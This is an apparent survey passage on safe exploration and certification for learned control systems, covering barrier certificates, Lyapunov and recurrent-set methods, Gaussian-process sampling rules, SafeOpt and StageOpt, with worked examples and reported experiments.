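A Lyapunov function has to fall everywhere in the region, which is more than safety requires. A quadrotor that flies up and down inside a cage never comes to rest, yet it is safe as long as it stays in the cage. A barrier certificate is a function h that is non-negative on a region and whose rate of change shows that the system cannot leave it. Wang and colleagues use the condition

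ḣ(x) + γh(x) ≥ 0,

with a positive constant γ. Well inside the region, h is large and may fall at a rate of up to γh. At the edge h is zero, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 and the system cannot cross. The condition has to hold for at least one control input that the motors can deliver. During flight, the controller picks the permitted input closest to the one the pilot or the exploration plan asks for.

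Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate on a two-dimensional system with known equations, using second-order polynomials for both. By their published formulas, both regions are ellipses, with an area of about 2.58 for the Lyapunov region and about 4.25, or 65% more, for the barrier region. The barrier ellipse is not centred on the resting point, as any ellipse from a quadratic Lyapunov function must be. The barrier condition gives a weaker guarantee, since it shows that the system stays inside the region but not that it comes to rest.

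With a partly unknown system, the test again uses a lower bound. Let q(x) be the highest value of ḣ + γh that a permitted input can achieve at x. If f(x) + G(x)a is the known motion under input a, and a Gaussian process predicts the rest, then

l_n(x) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + μ_n(x)) + max_a ∇h(x) · G(x)a − √β_n · |∇h(x)| · σ_n(x) + γh(x),

where the designer fixes √β_n by hand.

### Large balls inside, small balls at the edge

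On a uniform grid, every check point needs the same margin, (L_ḣ + γL_h)τ, where the two constants limit how fast ḣ and h can change. Wang and colleagues observe that a check point with more than this margin certifies more than its own grid cell. Their Proposition 3.2 takes any number k_τ ≥ 0 and states that if

l_n(x) ≥ (L_ḣ + γL_h) · k_τ τ,

then the barrier condition holds at every point within a distance k_τ τ of x. The grid spacing plays no real part here, because k_τ τ is simply a radius. Solving for the largest one gives

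r(x) = l_n(x) / (L_ḣ + γL_h).

This is the certified ball of the previous section, with a check point at its centre.

The proof uses the smoothness of the true motion to extend the condition from x to its neighbours. It shows that a suitable input exists at a neighbouring point y, but the flight controller only has the model's bound at y. If the model's uncertainty is much larger at y than at x, the controller may find no input that passes its test. This matters more for large balls than for a fine grid.

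To enlarge the region, the computer proposes a new h whose region contains the old one, then covers the gap between them with balls. Covering the gap is enough because a trajectory has to pass through it to get out. The balls are large in the interior, where the term γh adds to the margin. This term gets smaller towards the new edge, so the balls shrink and the check points have to be closer together. Once the balls cover the whole gap, the new region replaces the old one. If the lower bound is negative at some point in the gap, no ball can cover that point, and the computer has to propose a smaller region or wait for more samples.

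The table shows how much this can save on a line segment of length 1 with a combined Lipschitz constant of 2. The margin is m at the edge and rises by 1 per unit of distance from it. The table compares the number of check points when all balls have the same radius with the number when each ball is as large as its margin allows.

| Margin m at the edge | Check points with equal balls | Check points with balls of varying size |
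|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.002 | 250 | 6 |
| 0.0002 | 2,500 | 8 |

Making the margin ten times thinner requires ten times as many check points if the balls are all the same size, but only two more points if their sizes vary, since each ball reaches about three times as far from the edge as the one before. The saving is smaller in two or more dimensions, where the edge is a curve or a surface and small balls are needed along all of it.

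Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that weighed 1.4 times as much as in its model. It flew in a constant wind with a force equivalent to 0.1g, and its rotors could not push downwards. The aim was to learn how fast the quadrotor could safely fly up and down while staying within an ellipsoid 0.8 wide and 1.2 high. The barrier function contained the term −μż², where ż is the vertical speed and μ is an adjustable parameter. The highest permitted speed at mid-height is 1/√μ, so the method tries to lower μ.

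The run began with a conservative μ = 6.3 and ended with μ = 0.6, so the permitted speed rose from about 0.4 to about 1.3. The quadrotor never left the certified region. The check points lay closest together near the top and bottom of the ellipsoid. They were closer together for downward speeds than for upward ones, perhaps because the rotors could not push downwards to counter the model's errors.

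The simulation shows that the region can grow a great deal even when the model is seriously wrong. It doesn't show how much of this growth came from the choice of flights, because the paper doesn't compare its sampling rule with any other. The paper also doesn't count the check points that a uniform grid would have needed. The search was narrow, with only one parameter to learn and the shape of the region otherwise fixed in advance.

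### Sets to which the system returns

Removing part of an invariant set can leave a set that is no longer invariant, because trajectories from the remaining part may pass through the part that was removed. Even a close approximation of an invariant set may therefore fail to keep trajectories inside it. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (Shen, Bichuch and Mallada, 2022) replaces invariance with recurrence. A set is recurrent if every trajectory that starts in it always returns after leaving.

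They prove that this is enough for stability under mild conditions. The set must be closed and bounded, the resting point must be the only long-run destination of trajectories inside it, and the set's boundary must not contain any such destination. A set that meets these conditions is recurrent exactly when it lies in the region of attraction. Its shape doesn't matter, so it can be a ball or several separate balls, and there is no need to find a Lyapunov function.

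The learning algorithm starts with a ball that is too large, picks starting points in it at random and follows each trajectory for a fixed number of steps. When a trajectory fails to return, the algorithm shrinks the ball's radius to slightly less than that starting point's distance from the equilibrium. On a two-dimensional test system, learning a single ball took 7,024 starting points and 14 failures. A union of ten polyhedra fitted the true region better but took 46,819 starting points and 370 failures.

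This sampling is not safe, because the algorithm learns only from trajectories that fail to return, and on a real machine any of them could be a crash. The method therefore needs a simulator or a system that can fail without harm. The counts also make the method look better than it would in use, because Shen and colleagues ended each run when the region excluded every bad starting point on a reference grid, which a user would not have. Their proof guarantees a correct region only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

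Recurrence also lets the system leave the set temporarily, and it may reach an unsafe state while outside. In *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, Liu and Mallada (2025) set a deadline T for the return and remove from the set every state from which the system cannot stay safe until then. The same control input must both avoid unsafe states and bring the system back, but their algorithm tests these two requirements separately.

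### Certifying with fewer check points

*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) still uses a uniform grid to certify a learned Lyapunov function for railway power supplies. It requires V̇ < −Lτ, where τ is the grid resolution and L is an estimated Lipschitz constant.

Other recent methods choose their check points more selectively. Hsieh and colleagues evaluate the motion at several points around a region and use them together to bound the motion between them, which is less cautious than giving each point its own ball. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) builds the Lyapunov function from networks with a Lipschitz constant fixed by design. It then checks boxes of states, except in a small ball around the resting point, and splits any box it cannot decide. The paper reports shorter running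 times and better scaling to large networks.

Liu and Mallada apply splitting to whole trajectories. Under the same input, two trajectories that start a distance r apart are at most r · e^(L_f t) apart after time t, where L_f is a Lipschitz constant for the motion. If the trajectory from the centre of a cell always stays farther than this from the danger, every trajectory from the cell avoids it. A similar test can show that they all return. The algorithm splits undecided cells into cells one third as wide, and counts any still undecided at the finest permitted size as unsafe. Longer deadlines require much smaller cells because the bound grows exponentially with time. With L_f = 2 per second, it grows about 7-fold in one second and 55-fold in two.

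They tested the cell method on a three-dimensional problem in which one aircraft has to avoid another, and compared it with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method that finds the unsafe states by solving a differential equation on a grid. At the finest resolution, the cell method took 19.75 seconds and the standard method took 83.73 seconds. At coarser resolutions, the standard method was faster but missed between 5% and 49% of the unsafe volume, while the cell method missed none.

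The resting point causes a difficulty of its own, because margins vanish there and equal balls have to be tiny everywhere. Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, let the balls grow with distance from rest. Put the resting point at 0, and let φ_t be the state that the system reaches from x after time t. One trajectory certifies the whole ball of radius r around x if, at some time t before the deadline,

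e^(αt) · (‖φ_t‖ + r · e^(L_f t)) ≤ ‖x‖ − r.

The bracket on the left is the furthest any trajectory from the ball can be from rest at time t, and the right-hand side is the closest to rest any of them can have started. Every trajectory from the ball is therefore closer to rest at time t than at its start, and has approached at an average rate of at least α. The plain distance from rest serves as the Lyapunov function, even though it may temporarily rise before time t.

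Suppose the aim is to certify everything between an inner radius ρ and an outer radius R in d dimensions. The condition requires r to be less than ‖x‖, so equal balls would have to be smaller than ρ, and their number would grow like (R/ρ)^d. Siegelmann and colleagues instead divide the space into rings, each a fixed fraction of the size of the next, and scale the balls with the rings. Every ring then needs the same number of balls, so the total grows only with the logarithm of R/ρ. The saving is the same as in the one-dimensional case above, but here it holds in any number of dimensions because the margin vanishes at a single point rather than along an edge.

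The number of balls per ring still grows exponentially with the dimension. Even in the best case, their bound contains a factor of 9^d, which is 81 in two dimensions and 531,441 in six. The bound also grows as α approaches the true rate at which the system settles.

In practice the first covering can have very few cells. In the two-dimensional tests, with R = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, it has 40, while a covering with equal cells of the smallest size would need about 9,800. The algorithm then splits the cells that fail. Siegelmann and colleagues compared it with sum-of-squares optimization, which searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions. Their algorithm certified a faster return to rest in all six test cases. It was much slower in two dimensions, taking 8 to 103 seconds while sum-of-squares optimization took about one second. In three dimensions it took 50 to 131 seconds, compared with 55 to 633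 for sum-of-squares optimization.

Both covering methods start trajectories all over the state space, including in places not yet certified as safe, so the trajectories have to come from a simulator. To use such a covering during safe exploration, the computer would have to run the trajectories on the learned model and add the model's error to the distance each one has to clear.

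## Sampling where the dynamics are most uncertain

When the model is too uncertain to certify more states, the experimenter needs a new measurement and has to decide where to make it. The simplest rule is to measure the certified state with the largest predictive standard deviation:

x_{n+1} = the x in S_n with the largest σ_n(x).

Berkenkamp and colleagues used this rule for the pendulum. Wang and colleagues used it for the quadrotor and ended exploration when the certified region stopped growing. Every candidate is already certified, so a poor choice wastes samples without compromising safety.

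### Why the uncertainty has to fall

Suppose the model's variance at x is v and the noise variance is σ². One sample at x reduces the variance there to vσ²/(v + σ²). With σ² = 0.01, a variance of 1 drops to about 0.0099, and a variance of 0.01 drops to 0.005. The information that the sample provides about the unknown dynamics is

½ log(1 + v/σ²),

which is about 2.3 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, using natural logarithms. The information from successive samples adds up, and the total after n samples cannot exceed the information capacity γ_n.

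If the most uncertain certified state always had a standard deviation of at least s, each sample would add at least ½ log(1 + s²/σ²) to the information gained, and the total would grow at least in proportion to n. But the total cannot exceed γ_n, which grows more slowly than n for common kernels, so the largest standard deviation must at some point fall below s. Because the experimenter always measures the most uncertain certified state, the standard deviations of all the others are then below s too. Repeatedly measuring the same few states would not guarantee this for the rest.

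Berkenkamp and colleagues use this argument to prove that the region grows. While the region stays the same, the uncertainty inside it falls until the experimenter knows V̇ to within ε at every certified state. At that point the region either grows or already contains everything a learner with this accuracy could certify. The region can grow only finitely many times because there are finitely many check points. Because β_n increases with n, the proof also requires the product β_nγ_n to grow more slowly than n.

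### Samples where safety is already settled

In this proof the uncertainty has to fall everywhere in the region, including deep inside it, where more accuracy certifies nothing new. The system ẋ = −x + x³ from the previous section, with V(x) = x² and a required margin of 0.04, shows the problem. If the model predicts ẋ correctly but with an error margin m, a check point at x passes when

2x²(1 − x²) − 2|x|m > 0.04.

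To certify a point, the error margin m must be below about 0.33 at x = 0.5, 0.15 at 0.9, and 0.07 at 0.95. Suppose m is 0.12 around 0.5 and 0.10 near the edge of the certified region at 0.93. Under the rule, the experimenter samples at 0.5 because m is higher there, even though that point would still pass with m nearly three times as large. A sample near 0.93 could have brought 0.95 into the region.

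Since σ_n does not depend on the measured values, the experimenter could list the whole sequence of samples in advance for a fixed region and kernel, and the measured safety margins would not change it. The rule picks states at the edge fairly often, since they have measured neighbours on one side only and tend to stay uncertain for longer. But once the edge is even slightly less uncertain than the interior, the rule samples the interior next. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that measuring only near the boundary of the level set would use fewer samples without weakening the guarantees.

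An algorithm can also waste samples on parts of the region that the experimenter does not need. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) criticises earlier algorithms for learning whether every decision is safe, including decisions that have no bearing on the task. Its method takes decisions suggested by another algorithm and explores only as much as it needs to determine whether they are safe. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) adds a soft constraint to a predictive controller, which encourages it to visit uncertain operating regions until it has enough information for close-to-optimal control. The constraint then switches off automatically, and the controller performs only its main task. Neither method helps when the task is to certify as large a region as possible.

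### Uncertainty along the gradient

The rule also treats all errors in the dynamics alike, although some of them have no effect on safety. The uncertainty in V̇ comes only from the product ∇Vᵀg, where g is the unknown error of the designer's model. Let Σ_n(x) be the covariance matrix of the model's errors in the components of g. The variance of a weighted sum is the weights times the covariance matrix times the weights again, which gives

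variance of V̇(x) = ∇V(x)ᵀ Σ_n(x) ∇V(x).

An error perpendicular to the gradient moves the state along a level set of V, so it does not affect whether V falls and adds nothing to this variance.

Berkenkamp's and Wang's groups both multiply the uncertainty by the gradient in their safety tests, but omit the gradient when choosing the next sample. A directional rule would include it by sampling at the certified state where √(∇VᵀΣ_n∇V) is largest.

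For example, take V = x₁² + 4x₂², whose gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂), and suppose the errors in the two components are independent.

| | State A = (1, 1) | State B = (2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of V | (2, 8) | (4, 0.8) |
| Standard deviations of the two errors | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Sum of the two variances | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Variance of V̇ | 4 · 0.09 + 64 · 0.01 = 1.00 | 16 · 0.04 + 0.64 · 0.25 = 0.80 |
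| Standard deviation of V̇ | 1.0 | about 0.89 |

An experimenter who follows the directional rule samples at A, whereas one who ignores the gradient samples at B, where the sum of the variances is almost three times as large. V is steep in the second direction at A, so an error of only 0.1 in that component accounts for 64% of the variance of V̇. At B, an error five times as large in the same component accounts for 20%, because V is nearly flat in that direction.

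Correlated errors can reverse the order of A and B. If the two errors at A had a correlation of −0.5, they would partly cancel in V̇, and its standard deviation would fall to 0.72, below B's. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a single Gaussian process for all components together, which can represent this correlation, unlike a model that treats the components separately. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* uses a cautious safety test that adds the components' errors as if all were at their worst at once. That gives 1.4 for A and 1.2 for B, before multiplying by the confidence factor.

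The argument that the uncertainty has to fall also applies to the directional rule, because V̇ is a Gaussian process too and every measurement of the motion is also a measurement of V̇. The noise in that measurement is at most L_V times as large, where L_V is the steepest slope of V. The rule also moves samples outwards, because the gradient of a quadratic V grows with distance from rest. In the one-dimensional example, the error margin in V̇ is 0.12 at x = 0.5 and about 0.19 at x = 0.93, so the next sample goes to the edge. But the rule doesn't account for the safety margin, so it samples wherever the error in V̇ is largest, even if V falls so fast there that no plausible error could matter.

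### When an accurate model is the aim

Accuracy deep inside the region is useful to engineers who want a model of the machine as well as its limits. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) wanted to learn how the output of systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines depends on their settings, using a limited number of measurements and without entering critical regions. They chose the setting whose output has the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The entropy of a normal distribution with variance v is ½ log(2πev), which increases with v, so this is equivalent to the maximum-variance rule.

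Their method uses two models. One predicts the output, with a standard deviation s_n(x), and the other predicts the safety function q. The next sample is the x with the largest s_n(x) among those that satisfy

μ_n(x) − νσ_n(x) ≥ 0,

where μ_n and σ_n belong to the safety model. Schillinger, whose doctoral thesis developed the method further, explains that ν follows from the probability of safety that the engineer demands for each sample. A probability of 99% gives ν = 2.33. With 50%, ν is zero and the test ignores the uncertainty altogether.

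The safety model is a classifier that learns from numerical readings where the machine provides them, such as how far a temperature is below its limit. Elsewhere it learns only from the labels "safe" and "unsafe". For example, a machine far above its limit would break before anyone could take a steady reading. Schreiter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure and test the method on holding up an inverted pendulum. Any such bound depends on the number of samples, because a 1% risk per sample can add up to 25% over 25 samples.

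In 2016, Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues ran the first test of the method on a real machine, a car with a 1.4-litre petrol engine, in *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*. The settings were the engine speed and the action of the fuel pump, and the output was the fuel pressure p, which must not exceed a maximum p_max. They set q = 1 − p/p_max.

They replaced the classifier with an ordinary Gaussian process, partly because maximum-variance sampling works badly when an unsafe sample returns only a label. The output model then gets no new measurement, so its variance doesn't change. The same setting remains the most uncertain, and the next sample may land right beside the unsafe one.

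The original method also requires the kernel's length scales in advance, but engineers with a new machine don't know them. Length scales estimated from too few samples are often too long, and the model then predicts safety much too far from the sampled points. Schillinger and colleagues compared several remedies in simulation, averaging the results over ten runs of 25 samples each.

| How they set the length scales | Unsafe samples | Error of the final model | Share of the safe set recognised |
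|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 initial samples | 14.7 | 0.590 | 78% |
| From 12 initial samples | 1.2 | 0.038 | 99% |
| From 20 initial samples | 0.1 | 0.134 | 98% |
| During the run, with an upper limit for the safety model | 0.8 | 0.039 | 99% |

With 5 initial samples, almost three quarters of the next 20 were unsafe, although each had passed the safety test. With 20 initial samples, the run was safe, but only 5 samples remained for exploration. The variant with an upper limit starts with a length scale of a quarter of each setting's range and lets the length scale grow as data accumulate. It doesn't need many initial samples, and Schillinger and colleagues used it in the car.

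In two runs in the car, the method took on average 0.5 unsafe samples out of 25, all close to the boundary, and recognised 93% of the safe test points. The final model's error was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for samples spread evenly over the settings without regard to safety, so choosing the most uncertain setting did not improve accuracy over even spacing on this machine. The method's advantage was that the engineers did not need to know the safe settings beforehand.

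### Choosing whole trajectories

The output of many machines depends on recent inputs as well as the present one, so a single steady setting reveals little about them. In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018) therefore choose a whole stretch of input at a time. In their tests, each stretch is a ramp with five measurement points. It starts where the last one ended, so the computer chooses only the end point.

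For each candidate ramp, the model predicts five outputs and a five-by-five covariance matrix, but the computer needs a single number to rank the ramps. Zimmer and colleagues use the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume of the region where the outputs probably lie. Unlike the sum of the variances, the determinant accounts for overlap between measurements, so a ramp that measures nearly the same thing five times scores poorly. If two outputs each have a variance of 1, the sum is 2 however closely they are related, but the determinant is 1 if they are independent and 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9.

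A ramp passes the safety test if the probability that all five safety values are at least zero exceeds 1 − α. To keep the risk of any failure over N ramps below δ, Zimmer and colleagues set α = δ/N, because the probability that at least one ramp fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. For a 5% risk over 250 ramps, α is 0.0002. This bound assumes that the safety model's uncertainty estimates are already accurate after the initial ramps, which was not the case in the simulations with 5 initial samples.

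They also prove that the average determinant along the chosen ramps tends to zero, even though the set of permitted ramps keeps changing. This is weaker than the result of Berkenkamp and colleagues, and it does not show that the certified region grows. A small determinant also does not make every output predictable. For example, two outputs, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.99 between them have a determinant of only 0.02.

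The experiments isolate the effect of the sampling rule. The baseline draws ramps at random and takes the first that passes the same safety test. On a simulated system with a four-dimensional input, over five repetitions, choosing ramps by determinant reduced the model's error faster and covered the safe region faster, with less variation between runs. This supports choosing uncertain samples over random ones, but not over samples at the edge of the region.

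Zimmer and colleagues then modelled a high-pressure fluid system of the kind that injects fuel into engines. The model had seven inputs, which were present and past values of engine speed and pump action, and the pressure limit was 18 MPa. They started with 25 ramps around a point chosen by an expert and planned 250 more. They set α to 0.5, which allows each ramp a 50% chance of being unsafe, so their theorem gives no protection over 250 ramps. The system interrupted any ramp that exceeded the pressure limit. Without such a cut-out, an engineer would have to choose a far smaller α, which would slow exploration.

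A small α also makes the safety test slow to compute. The probability that a whole ramp is safe has no simple formula, so the computer estimates it by drawing random curves from the model and counting the unsafe ones. At α = 0.0002, even 10,000 draws would contain only about two unsafe curves for a ramp right at the limit. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) replaces the count with a provable bound based on the median of the most extreme value along the trajectory. Estimating a median takes far fewer draws, because half of them fall on each side of it. The paper reports that this sped up evaluation without slowing exploration, both in simulations and on a real engine.

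### A growing region in process control

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, a study by researchers at the engineering company ABB and the Stockholm university KTH, presents its method as a way to gather as much information as possible within a growing certified region. Its two-dimensional benchmark is a simulated system in which the designer knows the linear part of the motion and a Gaussian process learns the rest. The size of the certified region rose from 3,993 in the first iteration to 5,098 in the twelfth, which is the 27.7% growth mentioned earlier.

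The baseline for this figure is the method's own first iteration. The study tests no other sampling rule and compares the method only with controllers that lack the safety test. In the two-dimensional system, such a controller left the certified region while moving toward a target. In a simulation of three connected water tanks, one level briefly fell to 44.8% without the safety test, just below the permitted 45%, while the safe controller kept all levels within limits over five iterations.

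The method selects its targets by an upper-confidence-bound score, which adds about 2.54 standard deviations to the predicted mean. A target can therefore be chosen for its high predicted value even where the model's uncertainty is low, and this is mostly what happened. The uncertainty term was less than 5% of the mean in eleven of the twelve iterations and 32% in the other, the third. The standard deviation at the chosen target was never more than a sixth of the model's average. The study also proposes adding an information term to the controller that steers towards each target, but as written this term depends on the current state and not on the control input, so it cannot change which input the controller picks.

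About 96% of the growth came between the third and fourth iterations. The model's error figures change only at the fourth, seventh and tenth iterations, which suggests that the model was refitted every third iteration. Before the fourth iteration, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at only 37% of the test points, so there is little reason to trust the certificates from those iterations, even though no violation occurred. The jump came after the only target with a sizeable uncertainty term, but also after 900 training points were added, and the study does not show how much each contributed.

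Between the fourth and twelfth iterations, the number of training points rose from 1,000 to 3,400 and the average standard deviation fell by more than half, but the certified region grew by less than 3%.

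## Sampling at the edge of the certified region

A measurement deep inside the certified region can reduce the uncertainty there without certifying a single new point. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, therefore looks for expanders, the certified points whose measurement could enlarge the region. To test a certified point x, the computer assumes the most favourable outcome, which is that q(x) equals its upper bound. It then counts the uncertified points that the ball around x would reach:

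g_n(x) = number of points x′ outside S_n with u_n(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0.

A point x is an expander if g_n(x) is above zero, which means that a ball of radius u_n(x)/L around x would extend beyond the certified region.

Take the line from the earlier worked example, where q(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x and L = 2. Suppose that noisy measurements have so far certified everything from 0 to 0.6, and that three of the points have these intervals:

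| Point | Interval for q | Where the ball would end if the upper bound were true | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.55 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.75 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.9 | yes |

An experimenter who follows the maximum-uncertainty rule measures at 0.1, where the interval is widest. But even if q(0.1) turned out to be 0.9, the ball around that point would end inside the region. A measurement at 0.6 could move the edge as far as 0.9. (A sample at 0.1 would also narrow the intervals of its neighbours a little through the Gaussian process, but the expander test ignores this.)

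### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt looks for the best setting as well as for a large region. In its original form, one function measures both quality and safety, so the best setting is the one with the highest q. Each round has four steps:

1. Update the certified region S_n with the union rule.
2. Find the expanders.
3. Find the certified points that might be the best, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the region.
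4. Among the points from steps 2 and 3, measure the one with the largest width w_n, and update the intervals.

In the example, the third step makes the point at 0.1 a candidate again. It is not an expander, but its upper bound of 0.9 is above every lower bound in the table, so it might be the best point. Because its interval is the widest, SafeOpt would measure there before measuring at the edge.

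The certified region often stays the same for several rounds while the intervals narrow and fewer points qualify as expanders or possible optima. When the region grows, new candidates can appear.

Every certified point that could help certify a new one passes the expander test. Suppose every expander has a width below ε, and a learner who knew q to within ε could certify some new point x′ from the current certified region. Then q(x) − ε − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for some certified x. Since u_n(x) is at least q(x), x passes the expander test, so its width is below ε. The lower bound at x is therefore above q(x) − ε, and the next update certifies x′. This is why SafeOpt's region eventually contains the closure R̄_ε(S_0). SafeOpt doesn't use ε to choose its samples, but the experimenter can use it to decide when to stop.

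### Tests on random functions, films and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two simpler algorithms. GP-UCB measures the point with the highest upper bound, whether or not it is certified. Safe-UCB does the same but considers only certified points.

The first experiment used 100 random functions on a 50-by-50 grid, with 100 random safe starting points for each function and 100 samples per run. A number of GP-UCB's samples were unsafe, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely took an unsafe sample. SafeOpt also found better points than Safe-UCB on average. Points at the edge of the region often have a low q, so Safe-UCB sometimes never measured them and got stuck at a local optimum.

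The second test used a public set of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For one user, the algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations (*The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*) were above the threshold, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. Over 300 recommendations, GP-UCB covered practically all the films that a safe algorithm could have reached, but its recommendations had a lower average rating. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB, and both very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

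The third test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats, with 126 electrode configurations. A bad configuration is often painful. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe one, whereas SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to the same stimulations, so the algorithms started with more knowledge than a physician has about a new patient.

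The paper shows the violations in charts but doesn't give rates. The tests show that restricting samples to the certified region prevents most violations, and that seeking out the edge works better than only seeking high values. They don't show whether expanders are better than the maximum-uncertainty rule, because none of the algorithms compared used that rule.

### Expanding first and optimizing afterwards

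When the aim is a large region, the samples that SafeOpt takes at possible best points divert effort from expanding it. Even when the aim is to find the best setting, combining expansion and optimization is a problem if safety and quality are separate quantities. Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt for several safety conditions picks the point with the widest interval for any of the functions. If one function is a temperature and another is a gripping force, the choice depends on the units.

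*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that avoids this. In the first stage, it measures only expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time. In the second, it looks for the best setting inside the region, using GP-UCB or any other standard method. Because the stages are separate, the experimenter also doesn't need to measure quality during the first. A physician, for example, can start by asking the patient only about comfort.

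In simulations on a 25-by-25 grid, the safety functions varied a tenth as much as the quality function. Each algorithm ran from 10 starting points on each of 30 random sets of functions. StageOpt switched to the second stage when the region had not grown for 10 samples, or after 80 samples at the latest. Over the first 40 samples, the region grew similarly under StageOpt and SafeOpt. After that, StageOpt's region was at least as large as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found good settings sooner. The gain was modest. With one safety function, the best quality found after the 40th sample was between roughly 2.05 and 2.15 for both algorithms.

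The separation therefore does not seem to reduce expansion, and it removes the problem of units. Its drawback is that an experimenter who has to stop during the first stage will have a large region but know little about the best setting in it.

The same researchers then used a version of StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient, who gripped an object while a 32-channel electrode stimulated the spinal cord. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose no unsafe stimulation pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice.

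If the trials were independent, 564 without a violation would rule out a violation rate above about 0.5% at 95% confidence. This is much stronger evidence of safety than the 12 iterations of the process-control study. The evidence about performance is weaker, because the study had one patient and no competing algorithm. StageOpt also assumes that the patient's response to a pattern doesn't change, so some of the improvement over ten weeks could have come from rehabilitation.

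### Why the edge is enough

SafeOpt's expanders can lie well inside the certified region if L is small or the upper bounds are high. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the experimenter can ignore the interior and sample only on the boundary.

Suppose the experimenter has sampled until w_n is below ε everywhere on the boundary of the pessimistic set, the set where l_n(x) ≥ 0. Then no path along which q is at least ε can lead from this set to a point outside it. Such a path would have to leave the set at some point b, where the lower bound changes from non-negative to negative, so l_n(b) = 0. Because b lies on the path, q(b) is at least ε, and the upper bound at b is at least q(b). The width at b would therefore be at least ε, which contradicts the assumption.

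So no such path exists. Any safe point still outside the certified region either has a margin below ε or can be reached only through points whose margin is below ε. Further samples in the interior would not change this. On the line with ε = 0.05, the edge is then at 1.1 or beyond, as with SafeOpt.

The argument holds only if l_n is continuous, since otherwise l_n could jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. Prajapat and colleagues use a continuous kernel, which makes both bounds continuous. They also require the region to have no infinitely thin parts and no parts that touch at only a single point. They assume that a moving machine can get arbitrarily close to the boundary and still return. A pendulum that can turn in only one direction fails this condition, because it cannot back away from an obstacle.

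The argument does not hold on a grid, because there is no continuous path between grid points. Suppose ε is 0.05, the last certified grid point has an interval from 0.03 to 0.07, and its uncertified neighbour has one from −0.02 to 0.06. Sampling stops because the width at the certified point is 0.04, which is below ε, although the neighbour may be safe with a margin above ε. A finer grid or a smaller ε reduces this loss.

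Sampling at the edge is also riskier. Deep inside the region, a sample remains safe even if the interval is somewhat too narrow, but on the boundary the lower bound is exactly zero, which leaves no margin for that error. If an experimenter sets √β_n by hand, a value that caused no violations in the interior may therefore still be too small at the edge.

### Searching from both sides

An experimenter could find the boundary of a safe set much faster by sampling on both sides of it. If the experimenter on the line knows that exactly one edge lies between 0 and 2, and always samples the midpoint of the remaining interval, they find a safe point within 0.01 of the edge in eight samples. The safe method with L = 2 takes 17. But four of the eight samples, at 1.5, 1.25, 1.219 and 1.203, are unsafe.

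Methods for level-set estimation, the task of finding where a function crosses a threshold, do this in more dimensions. *Robust Transfer Learning for Active Level Set Estimation* (2024) describes two classic rules. The straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005, measures the point with the highest

1.96σ_n(x) − |μ_n(x)|,

here written for a threshold of zero. The score is high where the uncertainty is large and the prediction is close to the threshold. Gotovos and colleagues generalized it in 2013 to

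min{ u_n(x), −l_n(x) },

which is positive only if the interval contains values on both sides of zero. The two rules often perform about equally well, but the second needs a fixed list of candidate points because it keeps the best bounds found so far.

The second formula shows why such rules are unsuitable for safe exploration. The score is zero or negative at a certified point, where l_n is at least zero, and positive at a point that could be safe or unsafe. The rule therefore always selects an uncertified point as long as any undecided one is left. In the earlier single-sample example, the score is −0.59 at the certified point where the sample was taken, 1.11 at the undecided point one length scale away, and 2 at points far from all data.

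In a simulation, an unsafe query uses only computing time, so there is no reason to avoid it. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) therefore draws on level-set rules of this kind to find where a simulation model's behaviour changes.

The method in Chen and Fuge (2017), *Active Expansion Sampling for Learning Feasible Domains in an Unbounded Input Space*, comes closer to safe exploration because it also starts at a known point and expands outwards. It learns only from the labels "feasible" and "infeasible". It expands until it has found both labels, then follows the estimated boundary between them, where its model gives each label a probability of one half. When it has learned that boundary well enough, it moves further out to look for other feasible regions.

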